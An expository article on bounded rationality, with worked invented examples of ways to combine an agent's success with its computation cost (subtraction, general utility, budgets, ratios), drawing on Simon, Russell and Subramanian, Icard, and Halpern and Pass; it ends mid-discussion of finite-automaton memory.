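# Counting the cost of computation when comparing boundedly rational agents

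## What is being compared, and why the ideal agent is a poor yardstick

Bounded agents are decision-makers, human or artificial, with limited time, memory or other computing resources. Research on how well they choose combines decision theory, which measures how good a choice is, with the theory of computation, which measures the resources needed to reach it. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly under the name "bounded rationality", a term introduced in 1957 by the economist and cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon.

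Much of the work on boundedly rational agents compares one agent with another. One chess program may find stronger moves than another but use up most of its time finding them. A hospital's diagnostic system may give a more accurate answer than a rule of thumb, but ten minutes later. To decide which did better, an assessor has to weigh success, meaning how well the agent's actions turn out, against computation cost, meaning the resources the agent used to arrive at those actions. The traditional theory of rational choice provides a measure of success but leaves out computation cost.

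### Expected utility and the ideal agent

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Bounded Rationality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If each euro counts for one unit of utility, the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the probability of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to zero, so an agent that wants money should prefer the first gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. For instance, the agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and if it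 prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C.

The ideal agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility and needs no computation to find it. It can still be unlucky or ignorant of facts. As Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), perfect rationality does not require omniscience, because the agent works from its own beliefs. But the ideal agent does know everything that follows logically from what it already knows. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, and it makes the ideal agent a poor yardstick for boundedly rational agents.

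*Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) takes from the statistician I. J. Good the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Anyone who knows the definition of π can in principle work out the digit, so the theory allows no uncertainty about it, and an ideal agent would stake any sum on the right answer. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, to comply with the theory, a real bettor has to compute the digit even when computing it costs more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) opens with Savage's remark.

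Suppose the bet is free to enter and pays €20 for the right digit and nothing for a wrong one, and computing the digit costs €25 in machine time. A bettor who picks one of the ten digits at random wins €2 on average. A bettor who computes the digit wins €20 but loses €5 overall. The ideal agent wins €20 and pays nothing for computation, so its result doesn't help a bettor who must pay decide whether to compute or guess.

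Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not show it. Good later replied by treating the bettor's uncertainty as being about what an accomplice who knows the digit knows, which the bettor can be unsure of without contradiction. Other statisticians kept the ideal as the standard and built an index of how far a set of probabilities departs from coherence. Both replies repair the theory of belief without weighing the effort of computing against the prize.

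Chess illustrates the same point on a larger scale. Every position is objectively won, drawn or lost for the player to move, and the ideal player knows which. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. In two positions he tried, searching only for clearly won positions cut the number of lines to fewer than 100. That search takes little computation but can miss the best move, and no player has time for a complete search. Russell and Subramanian conclude more generally that because choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time, no perfectly rational agent exists in any nontrivial environment.

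The ideal agent is a poor yardstick for bounded agents because it leaves out computational efficiency, the quantity on which they differ. The objection is not that the ideal is unattainable, since an unattainable standard can still be useful, as a frictionless plane is in physics. *From substantive to procedural rationality* (Simon, 1976) calls the ideal kind of rationality "substantive" and defines it as depending on the agent only through the agent's goals. For given goals and a given environment, the right action is the same for a pocket calculator and a supercomputer. Simon adds that computational efficiency cannot be an issue for an omniscient being, because the being knows every consequence as soon as it knows the premises.

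### Behaviour, program and machine

To account for computation, we have to separate an agent's behaviour from its program, which decision theory usually treats as one. The behaviour is a function that assigns an action to every possible history of inputs. The program is the procedure that produces those actions when it runs on some machine. Russell and Subramanian define the two separately, then connect them through a machine that runs the program for one step at each tick of a clock. Each step takes the latest input and the program's internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action. The action may be null, which means the agent is still thinking.

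Every program on a given machine produces exactly one behaviour, but many programs can produce the same one. Two chess programs could play identical moves at identical moments, one by searching ahead and the other by looking positions up in an enormous stored table, yet use very different amounts of memory and processing. A function by itself only pairs inputs with outputs, so it has no running time and occupies no memory. Icard stresses that costs arise when something runs a program. It follows that only programs can be assigned a computational cost.

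Russell and Subramanian's measure of success needs four ingredients. Write *l* for the agent program, *M* for the machine and *E* for the environment, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state and a rule for what the agent perceives. The fourth ingredient is a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each whole history of states. An environment together with a utility function makes up a situation (their own term is "task environment"). Running *l* on *M* yields a behaviour, Agent(*l*, *M*). Placing that behaviour in *E* yields a history, and the program's value is the utility of that history:

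V(*l*, *M*, *E*) = U(effects(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*))

A designer seldom knows exactly which environment the agent will meet. If environment *E* has probability p(*E*), the value over the whole set is the weighted average

V(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ p(*E*) × V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where the bold **E** stands for the set. A chess program that averages 0.6 points a game against attacking opponents and 0.4 against defensive ones, and meets the first kind three times in four, has a value of 0.55.

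The formula has no separate term for computation, but it does account for time. While a slow program computes, it emits null actions and the environment moves on, which makes the resulting history worse if delay matters there. V depends on the program only through its behaviour, so the two chess programs with identical moves receive identical values, however much their electricity use differs. Memory counts only as a limit on which programs fit on *M*. An assessor who cares about electricity or memory for its own sake has to account for it separately, as Icard does by subtracting a cost from the measure of success.

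### Four standards of rationality

Most behaviours are out of reach for any particular machine. Those within reach form its feasible set:

Feasible(*M*) = { *f* : *f* = Agent(*l*, *M*) for some program *l* that *M* can run }

Feasibility is stricter than computability. A behaviour is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but feasible only if a program on the given machine gives it at the right moment. The set of feasible behaviours is therefore much smaller, and it often excludes the ideal agent's behaviour because the machine cannot work out the best action before the next input arrives.

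With these definitions, Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards that earlier writers had tended to blur. Perfect rationality is the standard of the ideal agent, whose behaviour has the highest value among all behaviours, feasible or not. Calculative rationality requires only that a program eventually return the action that would have been best when it began to deliberate. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, but it may take 10^50 times too long. It gives the same answers as the ideal agent but loses every game because its time runs out before it moves. It also ignores one of its inputs, the fall of the flag on the chess clock, which signals that it has lost.

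Under metalevel rationality, an agent carries out the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action it leads to for each decision. In chess with a time limit per move, it would examine exactly those continuations that lead to the strongest move the limit allows. This standard accounts for the time and computation that deliberation uses, but selecting those continuations also takes computation and is often harder than the original choice of move. Simple approximate forms of metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop, are useful in practice. Requiring an agent to achieve full metalevel rationality, however, could lead to a regress of thinking about thinking.

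The fourth standard, bounded optimality, applies to the program. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine and a set of environments if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value there:

*l*_opt = the program *l*, among all those that *M* can run, with the highest V(*l*, *M*, **E**)

The standard is attainable by construction. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory. A huge but finite number of distinct programs fit in that memory, so at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. That score already includes the effects of how the program allocates its thinking time, so the agent has no second optimisation to perform.

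Russell and Subramanian note that the metalevel standard and bounded optimality coincide for one decision in one situation. The two standards differ once a single program must make many decisions. A bounded-optimal chess program may well waste effort on some moves, because a finer rule for directing its search would use more computation across all its games than it saved. Such a program looks irrational when judged move by move, even though no other program performs better overall on that machine.

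### Where the charge for deliberation came from

The idea that a theory of rational choice should count the cost of choosing is older than these definitions. Simon argued in 1955 that limits on computing capacity belong among the constraints of a choice problem, just like limits on how fast an organism can move. He suggested that part of the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". He also observed that when gathering information is costly, an agent has to decide how much to gather, but he did not propose subtracting that cost. His own procedure, later known as satisficing, stops at the first option that is good enough, and he considered it an advantage that the agent need not explicitly estimate the cost of further information.

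In 1971 Good distinguished ordinary expected-utility maximisation, which he called "type I" rationality, from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian quote Simon's 1976 description of the overall problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs". Good and Simon both seem to have had in mind the right deliberation for each decision, which is why Russell and Subramanian class type II rationality with the metalevel standard, though they allow another reading.

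In 1987, Eric Horvitz, then working on medical decision systems at Stanford University, divided the total value of running a reasoning strategy into two components in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (reissued as Horvitz, 2013). The first is the value of what the strategy reveals about the problem, such as the likely effects of a treatment. The second is the disutility of the reasoning, such as the harm to a patient who waits, or the physician's inability to follow how the system reached its advice. An approximation can therefore be worth more than a complete analysis even when everyone knows it is less accurate. Horvitz also used the term "bounded optimality" for a system that selects the available strategy with the highest total value. Russell and Subramanian widened the choice to every program that the machine can run.

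### Assessment from outside

This comparison does not require an agent to compute its own score. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the utility function is external to both the agent and the environment, and it defines the problem the agent's designer has to solve. Some agents represent this function internally, but many do not. When any delay is ruinous, a program that consists of one fixed response can have the highest value without comparing costs and benefits.

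Icard answers the regress objection by relying on the fact that the assessor is outside the agent. If a rational agent had to calculate the best use of its resources before deliberating, it would first have to calculate how best to do that calculation, and so on. An assessor who compares programs from outside does not require the agent to make any of these calculations. The assessor may even conclude, without any deliberation by the agent, that the best program in a given situation is one that does not deliberate.

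This answer makes every verdict conditional. A psychologist who sets the payoffs of an experiment, a biologist who counts offspring and an engineer who defines a task can rank the same agents differently without any of them making a mistake. Icard accepts that a program is best only given what it means for things to go well and what the agent's limits are. An external ranking also gives little help to someone in the middle of a decision. Icard suggests using it to assess habits of mind, which a person might cultivate in advance, and that seems right for people. The difficulty is smaller for artificial agents, because a designer can choose the program.

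Bounded optimality has its own difficulty, because usually nobody knows which program is optimal. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot identify the optimal program for chess on their eight-megabyte computer, and Icard reports results according to which finding the best program for a task is often as hard as the task itself. V can still be used to compare programs, because it assigns a number to every program, not just the best one. We can run two programs in the same situations and rank them by their results without knowing the best one. They can even run on different hardware, since the machine is one of the arguments of V.

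Comparing programs with the ideal agent adds nothing to such a ranking. Within one situation the ideal agent's value is constant, so ordering programs by how far they fall short of it gives the same order as ordering them by success. When computation has a cost, the shortfall can be misleading. In the bet on π, the program that computes the digit wins as much as the ideal agent, while the program that guesses falls €18 short. But computing the digit takes €25 of machine time, so the guesser ends up €7 ahead. The practical problem is therefore how to order agents that all fall short of the ideal and differ both in how well they act and in how much computation they use.

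## Four ways to put computation cost into a score

When agents differ in both success and computation cost, their ranking depends on how an assessor combines the two. In an invented example, three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions on the same machine. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, so a program's success is the share of questions it gets right. Exact works through each question in 100 steps of computation and is always right. Sampler checks a few cases in 10 steps and is right 90 per cent of the time. Guess takes one step per question and always gives the same answer, which is correct for 60 per cent of the questions.

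The three programs rank Exact, Sampler, Guess by success alone, and therefore also by shortfall from the ideal agent. The four common ways to include steps in the score are to subtract a penalty for steps from success, let utility depend on steps in some more general way, set a limit on steps, or divide success by steps. Which program is best depends on the method used.

### Subtracting the cost

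Icard measures the overall value of running a program *l* by subtraction:

V(*l*) = U(*l*) − C(*l*)

Here U(*l*) is the program's success in a given situation, C(*l*) is the cost of its computation there, and V(*l*) is its net score. (Russell and Subramanian's V stood for success alone.) U and C will often be averages, because a program may do better or run longer on some inputs than on others. For Icard, a program is more rational the higher its net score, so every program has a degree of rationality, even one far from the best.

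Subtraction needs common units. Taking 100 steps away from a success of 1.00 means nothing until someone says how much success a step is worth. If each step has the price *p*, the net scores are 1.00 − 100*p* for Exact, 0.90 − 10*p* for Sampler and 0.60 − *p* for Guess. Three different prices put three different programs in the lead:

| Price per step | Exact | Sampler | Guess | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
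| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.5995 | Exact |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.595 | Sampler |
| 0.05 | −4.00 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Guess |

The lead changes where two net scores are equal. Exact uses 90 more steps than Sampler and gains 0.10 in success, so the two tie when the penalty per step is 0.10/90, or about 0.0011. Sampler uses 9 more steps than Guess and gains 0.30, so they tie at 0.30/9, or about 0.033. Sampler leads when the penalty is between those two values.

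An assessor can therefore often identify the best agent without knowing the exact cost per step. Sampler wins over a thirtyfold range of costs, so it is still the winner if the assessor knows only that a step costs between 0.002 and 0.02. The runner-up is less certain, because Guess overtakes Exact for second place at a cost of 0.40/99, or about 0.0040, per step.

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) uses a subtracted cost to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence. In its model, a person guesses whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 after reading as many signals as they choose from a series, each of which is right more often than not. A right guess scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each signal read subtracts a small amount *c*. After a certain number of signals, one more would raise the chance of a right guess by less than *c*, so the best program ignores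 the rest.

When reading signals has a cost, stopping early can be the best available strategy, even though it counts as a bias when compared with an ideal agent who reads every signal. Halpern and Pass assume this cost rather than measure it, so their model shows that stopping early could be worthwhile but doesn't establish that it is.

The main limitation of subtracting a fixed cost per step is that the hundredth step counts as much as the first, and a step counts the same whether the answer turns out right or wrong. Many real costs vary. Extra steps before a deadline may make no difference, for example, while a single step past it may lose the agent the whole prize.

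### Making utility depend on cost

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) make utility depend on computation cost as well as on the action and the facts. They call this cost "complexity", and it can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the difficulty of finding it. Utility may fall with complexity in any pattern, and subtracting the cost is one special case.

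Suppose the prize for a right answer in the invented example shrinks by 1 per cent with every step. Exact then scores 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Sampler scores 0.90 × 0.99^10, or about 0.81, and Guess scores 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.59. A wrong answer earns no prize, so taking more steps does not lower its score. Subtracting a fixed amount per step would not produce these same scores, whatever the amount.

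Halpern and Pass introduce the approach with a bet on prime numbers. A player receives a random odd number with *n* binary digits and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and giving up pays $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however large *n* is. But a right answer pays only $1 more than giving up, so the player should give up once the computation costs more than $1. Even a free guess has to be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time to beat the certain dollar.

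The 2011 paper formalizes a version of this bet as a decision problem with eight components. In the table, *l* is again a program, *s* a state, *t* an input, *a* an action and *c* a cost.

| Component | What it is | In the primality problem |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states, meaning everything the agent may be unsure of | Which numbers are prime, and how each program will behave |
| T | The possible inputs, which Halpern and Pass call types | Whole numbers below 2^40, about 1.1 trillion |
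| A | The possible actions | "Not prime", "prime" and "pass" |
| Pr | A probability for each pair of state and input | The agent's beliefs about the number and the programs |
| L | The programs the agent can choose from | A set of tests for primality |
| C(*l*, *s*, *t*) | The cost of running *l* on input *t* in state *s* | 0 if the program finishes within 2^20 steps, about a million, and 10 if not |
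| O(*l*, *s*, *t*) | The action that *l* produces on input *t* in state *s* | One of the three answers |
| u(*s*, *t*, *a*, *c*) | The utility of the action and the cost together | 10 − *c* for a right answer, 1 − *c* for a pass |

Ordinary decision theory already has states, actions, probabilities and a utility function. The additions that matter are the set of programs and the functions C and O, which connect each program to its cost and its action. A program's expected utility is then

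EU(*l*) = Σ Pr(*s*, *t*) × u(*s*, *t*, O(*l*, *s*, *t*), C(*l*, *s*, *t*))

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and input. For each pair, the assessor looks up what the program outputs and what it costs, finds the utility of that combination, and weights it by the pair's probability.

Suppose a program divides the input by each whole number from 2 up to its square root, stopping when it finds a divisor. It needs only one division for an even number. For a prime just below 2^40, it needs about a million divisions, each taking several steps, so it misses the deadline. Its answer is right, but it earns 10 − 10 = 0, while a program that passes at once earns 1. Halpern and Pass therefore attach a cost to each pair of program and input. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, whose 1986 work they generalise, based the cost on the number of internal states in a simple automaton, which is the same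 for every input.

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a compromise that the option to pass allows, in which the agent runs a quick test and passes if no answer has appeared after a short time. If such a test settled 80 per cent of inputs correctly before the deadline, the program would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. A program that kept computing on the remaining inputs until it had the right answer would average 8.0, because it would earn nothing on them.

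The best program also depends on which numbers are likely to come up. Halpern and Pass do not fix a payoff for wrong answers in the formal version, but in the informal version a wrong answer loses as much as a right one wins, so −10 is a natural choice. If every number below 2^40 is equally likely, a program that always answers "not prime" averages about 9.25 without examining the input, because only about one in 27 of those numbers is prime. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the same program averages 0 and does worse than passing.

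Halpern and Pass use this contrast to put a value on learning a better algorithm. Suppose the agent learns of a test for primes that is always right and always finishes in time, so that using it would earn 10. When every number is equally likely, the news is worth little, because a constant answer already does nearly as well. When primes are as common as non-primes, the agent may have no option much better than passing, in which case the news is worth close to 9. The ideal agent would gain nothing from the news in either case.

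### Why the agent must be unsure of its own program

The least familiar part of the model is that states include what a program will output and how long it will run. These are mathematical facts, so an ideal agent is certain of them, which makes the problem trivial. Suppose the agent sees the number and then chooses a program. The best program simply prints the correct answer, "prime" or "not prime", and stops, which takes almost no time. An agent certain of every mathematical fact would pick that program and earn the full 10, but only because it knew the answer before choosing.

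Halpern and Pass offer two remedies. In their 2014 paper, the agent chooses a program before seeing the number, so it must use the same program for all inputs, and neither constant program is right on all of them. In their 2011 paper, they add mathematically impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime or a program stops sooner than it really does. The agent's probabilities over these states represent its mistaken or incomplete beliefs. Savage's bettor could be unsure of a digit of π in the same way.

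Uncertainty about running time and uncertainty about correctness affect the score differently. An agent might be sure that a test gives right answers but think it has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time. The expected utility is then 10 − (1/3 × 10), or about 6.7. If the agent is instead sure that the test will finish but gives it a two-thirds chance of being right, and a wrong answer again scores −10, the expected utility is 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 10, or about 3.3. The agent may also be unsure whether the program will answer or pass.

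These numbers describe how good a program looks to the agent. An outside assessor can run the program on a sample of inputs and replace the agent's beliefs with measured error rates and running times. The two scores will differ if the agent overrates its program, and a ranking of agents should use the measured score. The assessor should also require each program to handle the whole sample, because otherwise a program that only prints the right answer to a single question will score higher than every real test.

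The expected utility does not include the effort of choosing the program. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent already knows, from experience or theory, how the available programs behave. An assessor who only compares finished programs can leave this effort out, but one who wants to know whether the better program was worth developing needs to include it, and can do so by counting the difficulty of finding a program as part of its complexity.

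The weakness of this form is that it is too general. Halpern and Pass point out that any computable way of playing a game can be made the best by assigning high enough costs to every alternative. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know are imperfect, because switching takes effort. That is a fair defence of including such costs, but it does not show how large an assessor should make them.

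The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev raised a related objection in a commentary on *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), which proposes explaining human thought as the best use of limited mental resources. He argued that for most laboratory tasks, a researcher can find some set of assumed limits under which people's behaviour looks close to rational. Subtracting computation cost at one fixed rate leaves less room for this because, as Icard notes, the same conversion factor has to apply to every program, so a theorist cannot adjust it for each one. With a general utility function, an assessor needs to fix the function before seeing how the agents perform.

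### Setting a computation budget

Where computation has a hard limit, the assessor can avoid pricing it at all. Icard's "panoramic" approach admits only programs that stay within a fixed budget and then compares them by success alone. With a budget *B*, the rule is

V(*l*) = U(*l*) for every program with C(*l*) ≤ *B*

and programs that exceed *B* are out of the comparison. A limit of 50 steps excludes Exact and puts Sampler first, by 0.90 to 0.60. A limit of 100 steps readmits Exact, which then wins, and a limit below 10 leaves only Guess. The rule needs no common units, because it never weighs steps against right answers.

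A budget suits resources that an agent either has or lacks, such as the memory of a particular machine. Halpern and colleagues trace this approach to work by the game theorist Abraham Neyman in 1985, a year before Rubinstein began treating computation as a cost. They also describe a model by the economist Andrea Wilson in which an agent receives signals about a fixed state of the world and must make a decision when the signals stop, which it cannot predict. The agent's memory can be in only *N* different states. Wilson worked out the best program of that size and argued that the beliefs of two such agents can move further apart after they see the same evidence. Halpern and Pass obtain a similar result by assigning a cost to each piece of evidence, so the result doesn't depend on whether the modeller gives computation a cost or limits it.

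Another of their examples shows how a computation budget can change the value of information. A secret worth $1 million to the agent lies in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so the standard calculation gives them no value. But without them, an agent that can try only 2^20 combinations has about one chance in a million of opening the safe, so its expected gain is about $0.95. With them, it can try every remaining combination and gain the full $1 million. An ideal agent that could try all 2^40 combinations at no computational cost would not need the first 20 digits.

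Icard treats Simon's satisficing as a special case of the panoramic approach. The assessor sets a level of success that is good enough and counts all programs that reach it as equal. With a level of 0.85, Exact and Sampler tie, although Exact uses ten times as many steps.

That tie shows the weakness of any budget, which is that it ignores how many steps each admitted program uses. Suppose that a fourth program is right 92 per cent of the time and takes 50 steps. Under the 50-step limit it takes first place from Sampler, although it uses five times as many steps for an extra 0.02 of success. Under subtraction it beats Sampler only if the price per step is below 0.02/40, or 0.0005, and it beats Exact only if the price is above 0.08/50, or 0.0016. A budget can therefore give first place to a program that subtraction would not put first at any price. A trivial change in the limit can also change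 which program comes first, since raising it from 99 steps to 100 gives first place to Exact.

### Dividing success by cost

Engineers and psychologists often report performance as a rate, such as correct answers per second or per unit of energy. The score is

R(*l*) = U(*l*) / C(*l*)

Exact gets 0.01 right answers per step, Sampler 0.09 and Guess 0.60. Guess ranks first at any price *p* per step, because *p* divides all three scores by the same number. A ratio, like a budget, doesn't require right answers and steps to be converted to the same units.

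The ratio is the right measure when time is the only scarce resource and there is always another question to answer. In 1,000 steps, Exact answers 10 questions and gets 10 right, Sampler answers 100 and gets 90 right, and Guess answers 1,000 and gets 600 right. Lieder and Griffiths describe some psychological experiments close to this arrangement, in which people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. Participants make a series of these judgements at their own pace and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Researchers calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to maximise this rate. They found that people gather more, whereas earlier research on judgement had often concluded that people decide too quickly.

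The ratio can be misleading when the number of questions is limited. Suppose there are 100 questions and 1,000 steps. Guess has a high rate, but it finishes after 100 steps with 60 right answers and has no questions left for the other 900 steps. Sampler uses all 1,000 steps and gets 90 right.

Dividing success by computation cost favours programs that use almost no computation, because success has a ceiling and cost can shrink towards zero. Exact has less than twice the success of Guess but takes 100 times as many steps, so no improvement in its answers could raise its score to Guess's. If Guess took half a step instead of one, its score would double with no more right answers, and a program that took no steps would have no finite score.

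The ratio is more sensible if it also counts the time that every program has to spend, such as the time to fetch each question. If fetching a question takes as long as *d* steps of computation, Sampler scores 0.90/(10 + *d*) and Guess scores 0.60/(1 + *d*). Sampler beats Guess once *d* exceeds 17, and Exact beats Sampler only when *d* exceeds 800.

Ratios also depend on where the scale of success begins. Guess never looks at the question, so an assessor might reasonably count only success above its 60 per cent. Guess then scores zero, and Sampler leads with 0.30/10 = 0.03 per step, against 0.004 for Exact. Subtracting the cost of computation from success avoids this problem, because taking 0.60 from every program's success leaves the order unchanged. When values are negative, a ratio also favours the slower of two programs that lose the same amount. A program that loses one point in 100 steps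 has a ratio of −0.01 and ranks above one that loses a point in a single step, which has a ratio of −1.

The program with the highest ratio also has the highest net score when the price per step equals that ratio. In the invented example that price is 0.60, at which Guess breaks even, Sampler scores −5.10 and Exact scores −59. This is about eighteen times the price at which Guess first overtakes Sampler. Someone who ranks the programs by success per step is in effect charging that price for computation, which is reasonable only if each step spent on one question could otherwise have gone to another.

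### Whether success already includes the cost

A more basic objection applies to any separate cost term. Thinking is costly because of its consequences, such as acting too late or having nothing left for the next problem. If utility covers everything that happens to the agent, it already includes those losses, and subtracting a separate cost counts them twice.

To see the double counting in the invented example, suppose a new question arrives every 10 steps and disappears when the next one comes, unless the program has already started on it. Exact spends 100 steps on each question it answers and misses nine out of ten, so it gets 10 per cent of all the questions right. Sampler still gets 90 per cent right and Guess 60 per cent. These success rates already reflect Exact's slowness, so a separate penalty for the same lost time would count it twice, though a penalty for electricity would not.

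Lieder and Griffiths use both kinds of formula. They define the best mind for a given brain and environment as the one with the highest expected utility over the agent's whole life. This definition has no cost term, but lifetime utility already reflects delay, as Russell and Subramanian's V does. Applying the definition would mean optimising over an entire lifetime, so for a single decision they use a shorter formula, the expected utility of the result minus the expected opportunity cost of the time and mental resources used. Those resources are no longer available for later decisions, and the cost term accounts for that later part of the agent's life, which the shorter formula otherwise leaves out.

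Icard accepts the objection only if the assessor has a complete list of the relevant uses of a resource. A separate cost is then redundant, because comparing the uses directly shows what each one displaces. His example is a set of neurons that the brain uses to recognise both words and colours. Using them for words interferes with using them for colours. An assessor who scores each possible wiring of the brain on both tasks will see that loss in the results. Icard recommends the panoramic approach in such cases.

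Most resources have too many uses to list. Icard calls such resources "causally promiscuous", a term he borrows from the philosopher Colin Klein. For example, neurons use ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, to maintain their electrical charge and to build proteins and chemical messengers, all of which support many different mental functions. Time is an even clearer example, since virtually every process takes some. Nobody can score a program on everything the agent might have done with the same energy or time. But one molecule of ATP is as good as another, so an assessor can count how many a program uses and treat the count as a proxy for the value of those alternatives.

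This seems a good reason to keep a cost term, but it makes the term an approximation. It works best when the value of the resource elsewhere stays roughly constant, which may not hold inside a single agent. In *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, Haas and Klein (2020) object that Lieder and Griffiths' method cannot capture how different mental processes compete for shared resources. They argue that a full account has to include interactions between processes within a single episode, over an individual's development and over evolution. If they are right, the correct cost for a step depends on what else the agent is doing at the time, and a fixed cost will be too high for a program that runs when the resource is idle and too low for one that runs when other processes need it.

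## What counts as a cost, and in what units

The comparison of Exact, Sampler and Guess counted only steps. But programs also use memory and energy, and the ranking of two programs can depend on which resource an assessor counts. Of the two chess programs with identical moves, the one with the stored table ranks above the one that searches if the assessor counts processing, but below it if the assessor counts memory.

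### Six quantities to charge for

Icard sorts the measures of cost researchers have used by how abstract they are. Metabolic costs, such as the energy neurons use, are the most concrete. Computational costs count the steps or parts of a model computer, and informational costs depend only on how the agent's choices vary.

| Quantity | What the assessor counts | Agents it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Steps or seconds between input and action | Programs that look up stored answers |
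| Memory | Storage in use while the program runs | Programs that work results out again instead of keeping them |
| Internal states | Distinct conditions the program can be in between inputs | Programs that forget most of what they observe |
| Elementary operations | Memory look-ups, comparisons, samples and the like | Programs that get a lot done in each operation on the list |
| Information | How far the agent's choices depart from a default | Agents with good habits, and agents that treat most situations alike |
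| Energy | Joules or, in a brain, molecules of ATP | Agents that run on efficient hardware |

Running time and the number of operations differ when a machine can do several things at once. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, note that parallel processing can greatly shorten an exhaustive search without reducing the number of options the agent inspects. A single processor finds the best of a million options by inspecting them one after another. With enough processors, a machine can compare the options in pairs, then the winners in pairs, and so on, finishing in about 20 rounds, but it still inspects all million. Someone waiting for the answer would count rounds, while someone paying for the processors would count inspections.

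Measuring a program's cost by its bits of memory gives very different results from measuring it by its number of possible internal states, though the two measures sound alike. Ten bits of memory can be in 2^10, or 1,024, different states, and 20 bits can be in about a million. Going from 10 bits to 20 therefore doubles the program's cost if each bit has a fixed cost, and multiplies it by about a thousand if each state does.

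Psychologists often count elementary mental operations because they cannot trace the chemistry behind a whole train of thought. One memory look-up stands for the activity of many neurons over some period. The count depends on what the theorist treats as one operation. A person who recalls a familiar route with a dozen turns has performed one look-up if the route counts as a single memory, and a dozen if each turn counts separately.

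Energy is the most physical of the six, and some measures of intelligence across many situations also use it. Icard reports that researchers assume longer and thicker connections in the brain cost more. Energy use depends on the machine as well as the program, so the same program uses less energy on a newer chip. An assessor comparing programs by energy has to run them on the same hardware.

### Opportunity cost and the conversion factor

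These quantities matter because an agent could have used the same resources for something else. Economists call the value of what it gives up the opportunity cost. Suppose a computer spends an hour planning delivery routes when it could have spent that hour either checking invoices, which is worth €8, or sorting mail, which is worth €3. The opportunity cost of planning is €8, because the computer could have done only one of the other tasks and checking invoices is worth more. If the computer had nothing else to do, the opportunity cost would be zero.

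Icard treats opportunity cost as the true cost of computation. On his account, energy and memory are worth only what the agent can get in exchange for them. The assessor's figure need not match the agent's own sense of effort, since people may find hard thinking unpleasant without any idea of what else they could have done with the time.

An assessor who uses the amount of a resource as a proxy for its opportunity cost assumes that the two are proportional. If *Q*(*l*) is the measured amount and C(*l*) the true cost, the assumption for any two programs is

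C(*l*₁) / C(*l*₂) = *Q*(*l*₁) / *Q*(*l*₂)

The ratio *Q*(*l*)/C(*l*) is then the same number for every program. Icard calls it the conversion factor, β, and the net score becomes

V(*l*) = U(*l*) − *Q*(*l*)/β

The cost of computation is therefore 1/β. If 200 steps are worth one unit of success, β is 200 and each step costs 0.005 units of success. Sampler leads at that cost. In empirical work, researchers often choose the β that best fits their data.

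Cost is not proportional to the amount of a resource used when each unit becomes more valuable as the resource runs out. Icard notes that theorists have recognised since at least the 1730s that the value of money or time grows more slowly than its quantity. Suppose that a battery holding *x* units of charge is worth √*x* to a robot, and that it starts with 100 units. A program that uses 10 units lowers the battery's value from 10 to about 9.49, a cost of 0.51. A program that uses 90 units lowers it from 10 to about 3.16, a cost of 6.84. The second program uses nine times as much charge but costs about thirteen times as much, so applying the first program's cost per unit to the second would understate its cost. Icard defends assuming proportionality for modest quantities, where the difference is small.

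It also fails when programs use resources in different proportions. An assessor who measures only time will penalize the chess program with the stored table too little if memory is also scarce. Changing β cannot correct this, because it multiplies both programs' penalties by the same factor. Changing β also cannot account for the competition between mental processes that Haas and Klein describe.

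### Memory as a number of states

A program's internal state is everything it carries over from one input to the next. Limiting the number of states limits the agent's memory without specifying how it stores anything. A program with a finite number of states is called a finite automaton. It has a list of states, an action for each state, and a rule for moving between states when an input arrives.

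Icard gives the example of an agent that watches a coin being flipped and then has to say which of two equally likely coins it is. One lands heads 99 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. An agent with plenty of memory can count tails. After 100 flips, its best rule is to name the 90 per cent coin if it has seen at least four tails. This rule needs five states to count to four, and it is right about 99 per cent of the time.

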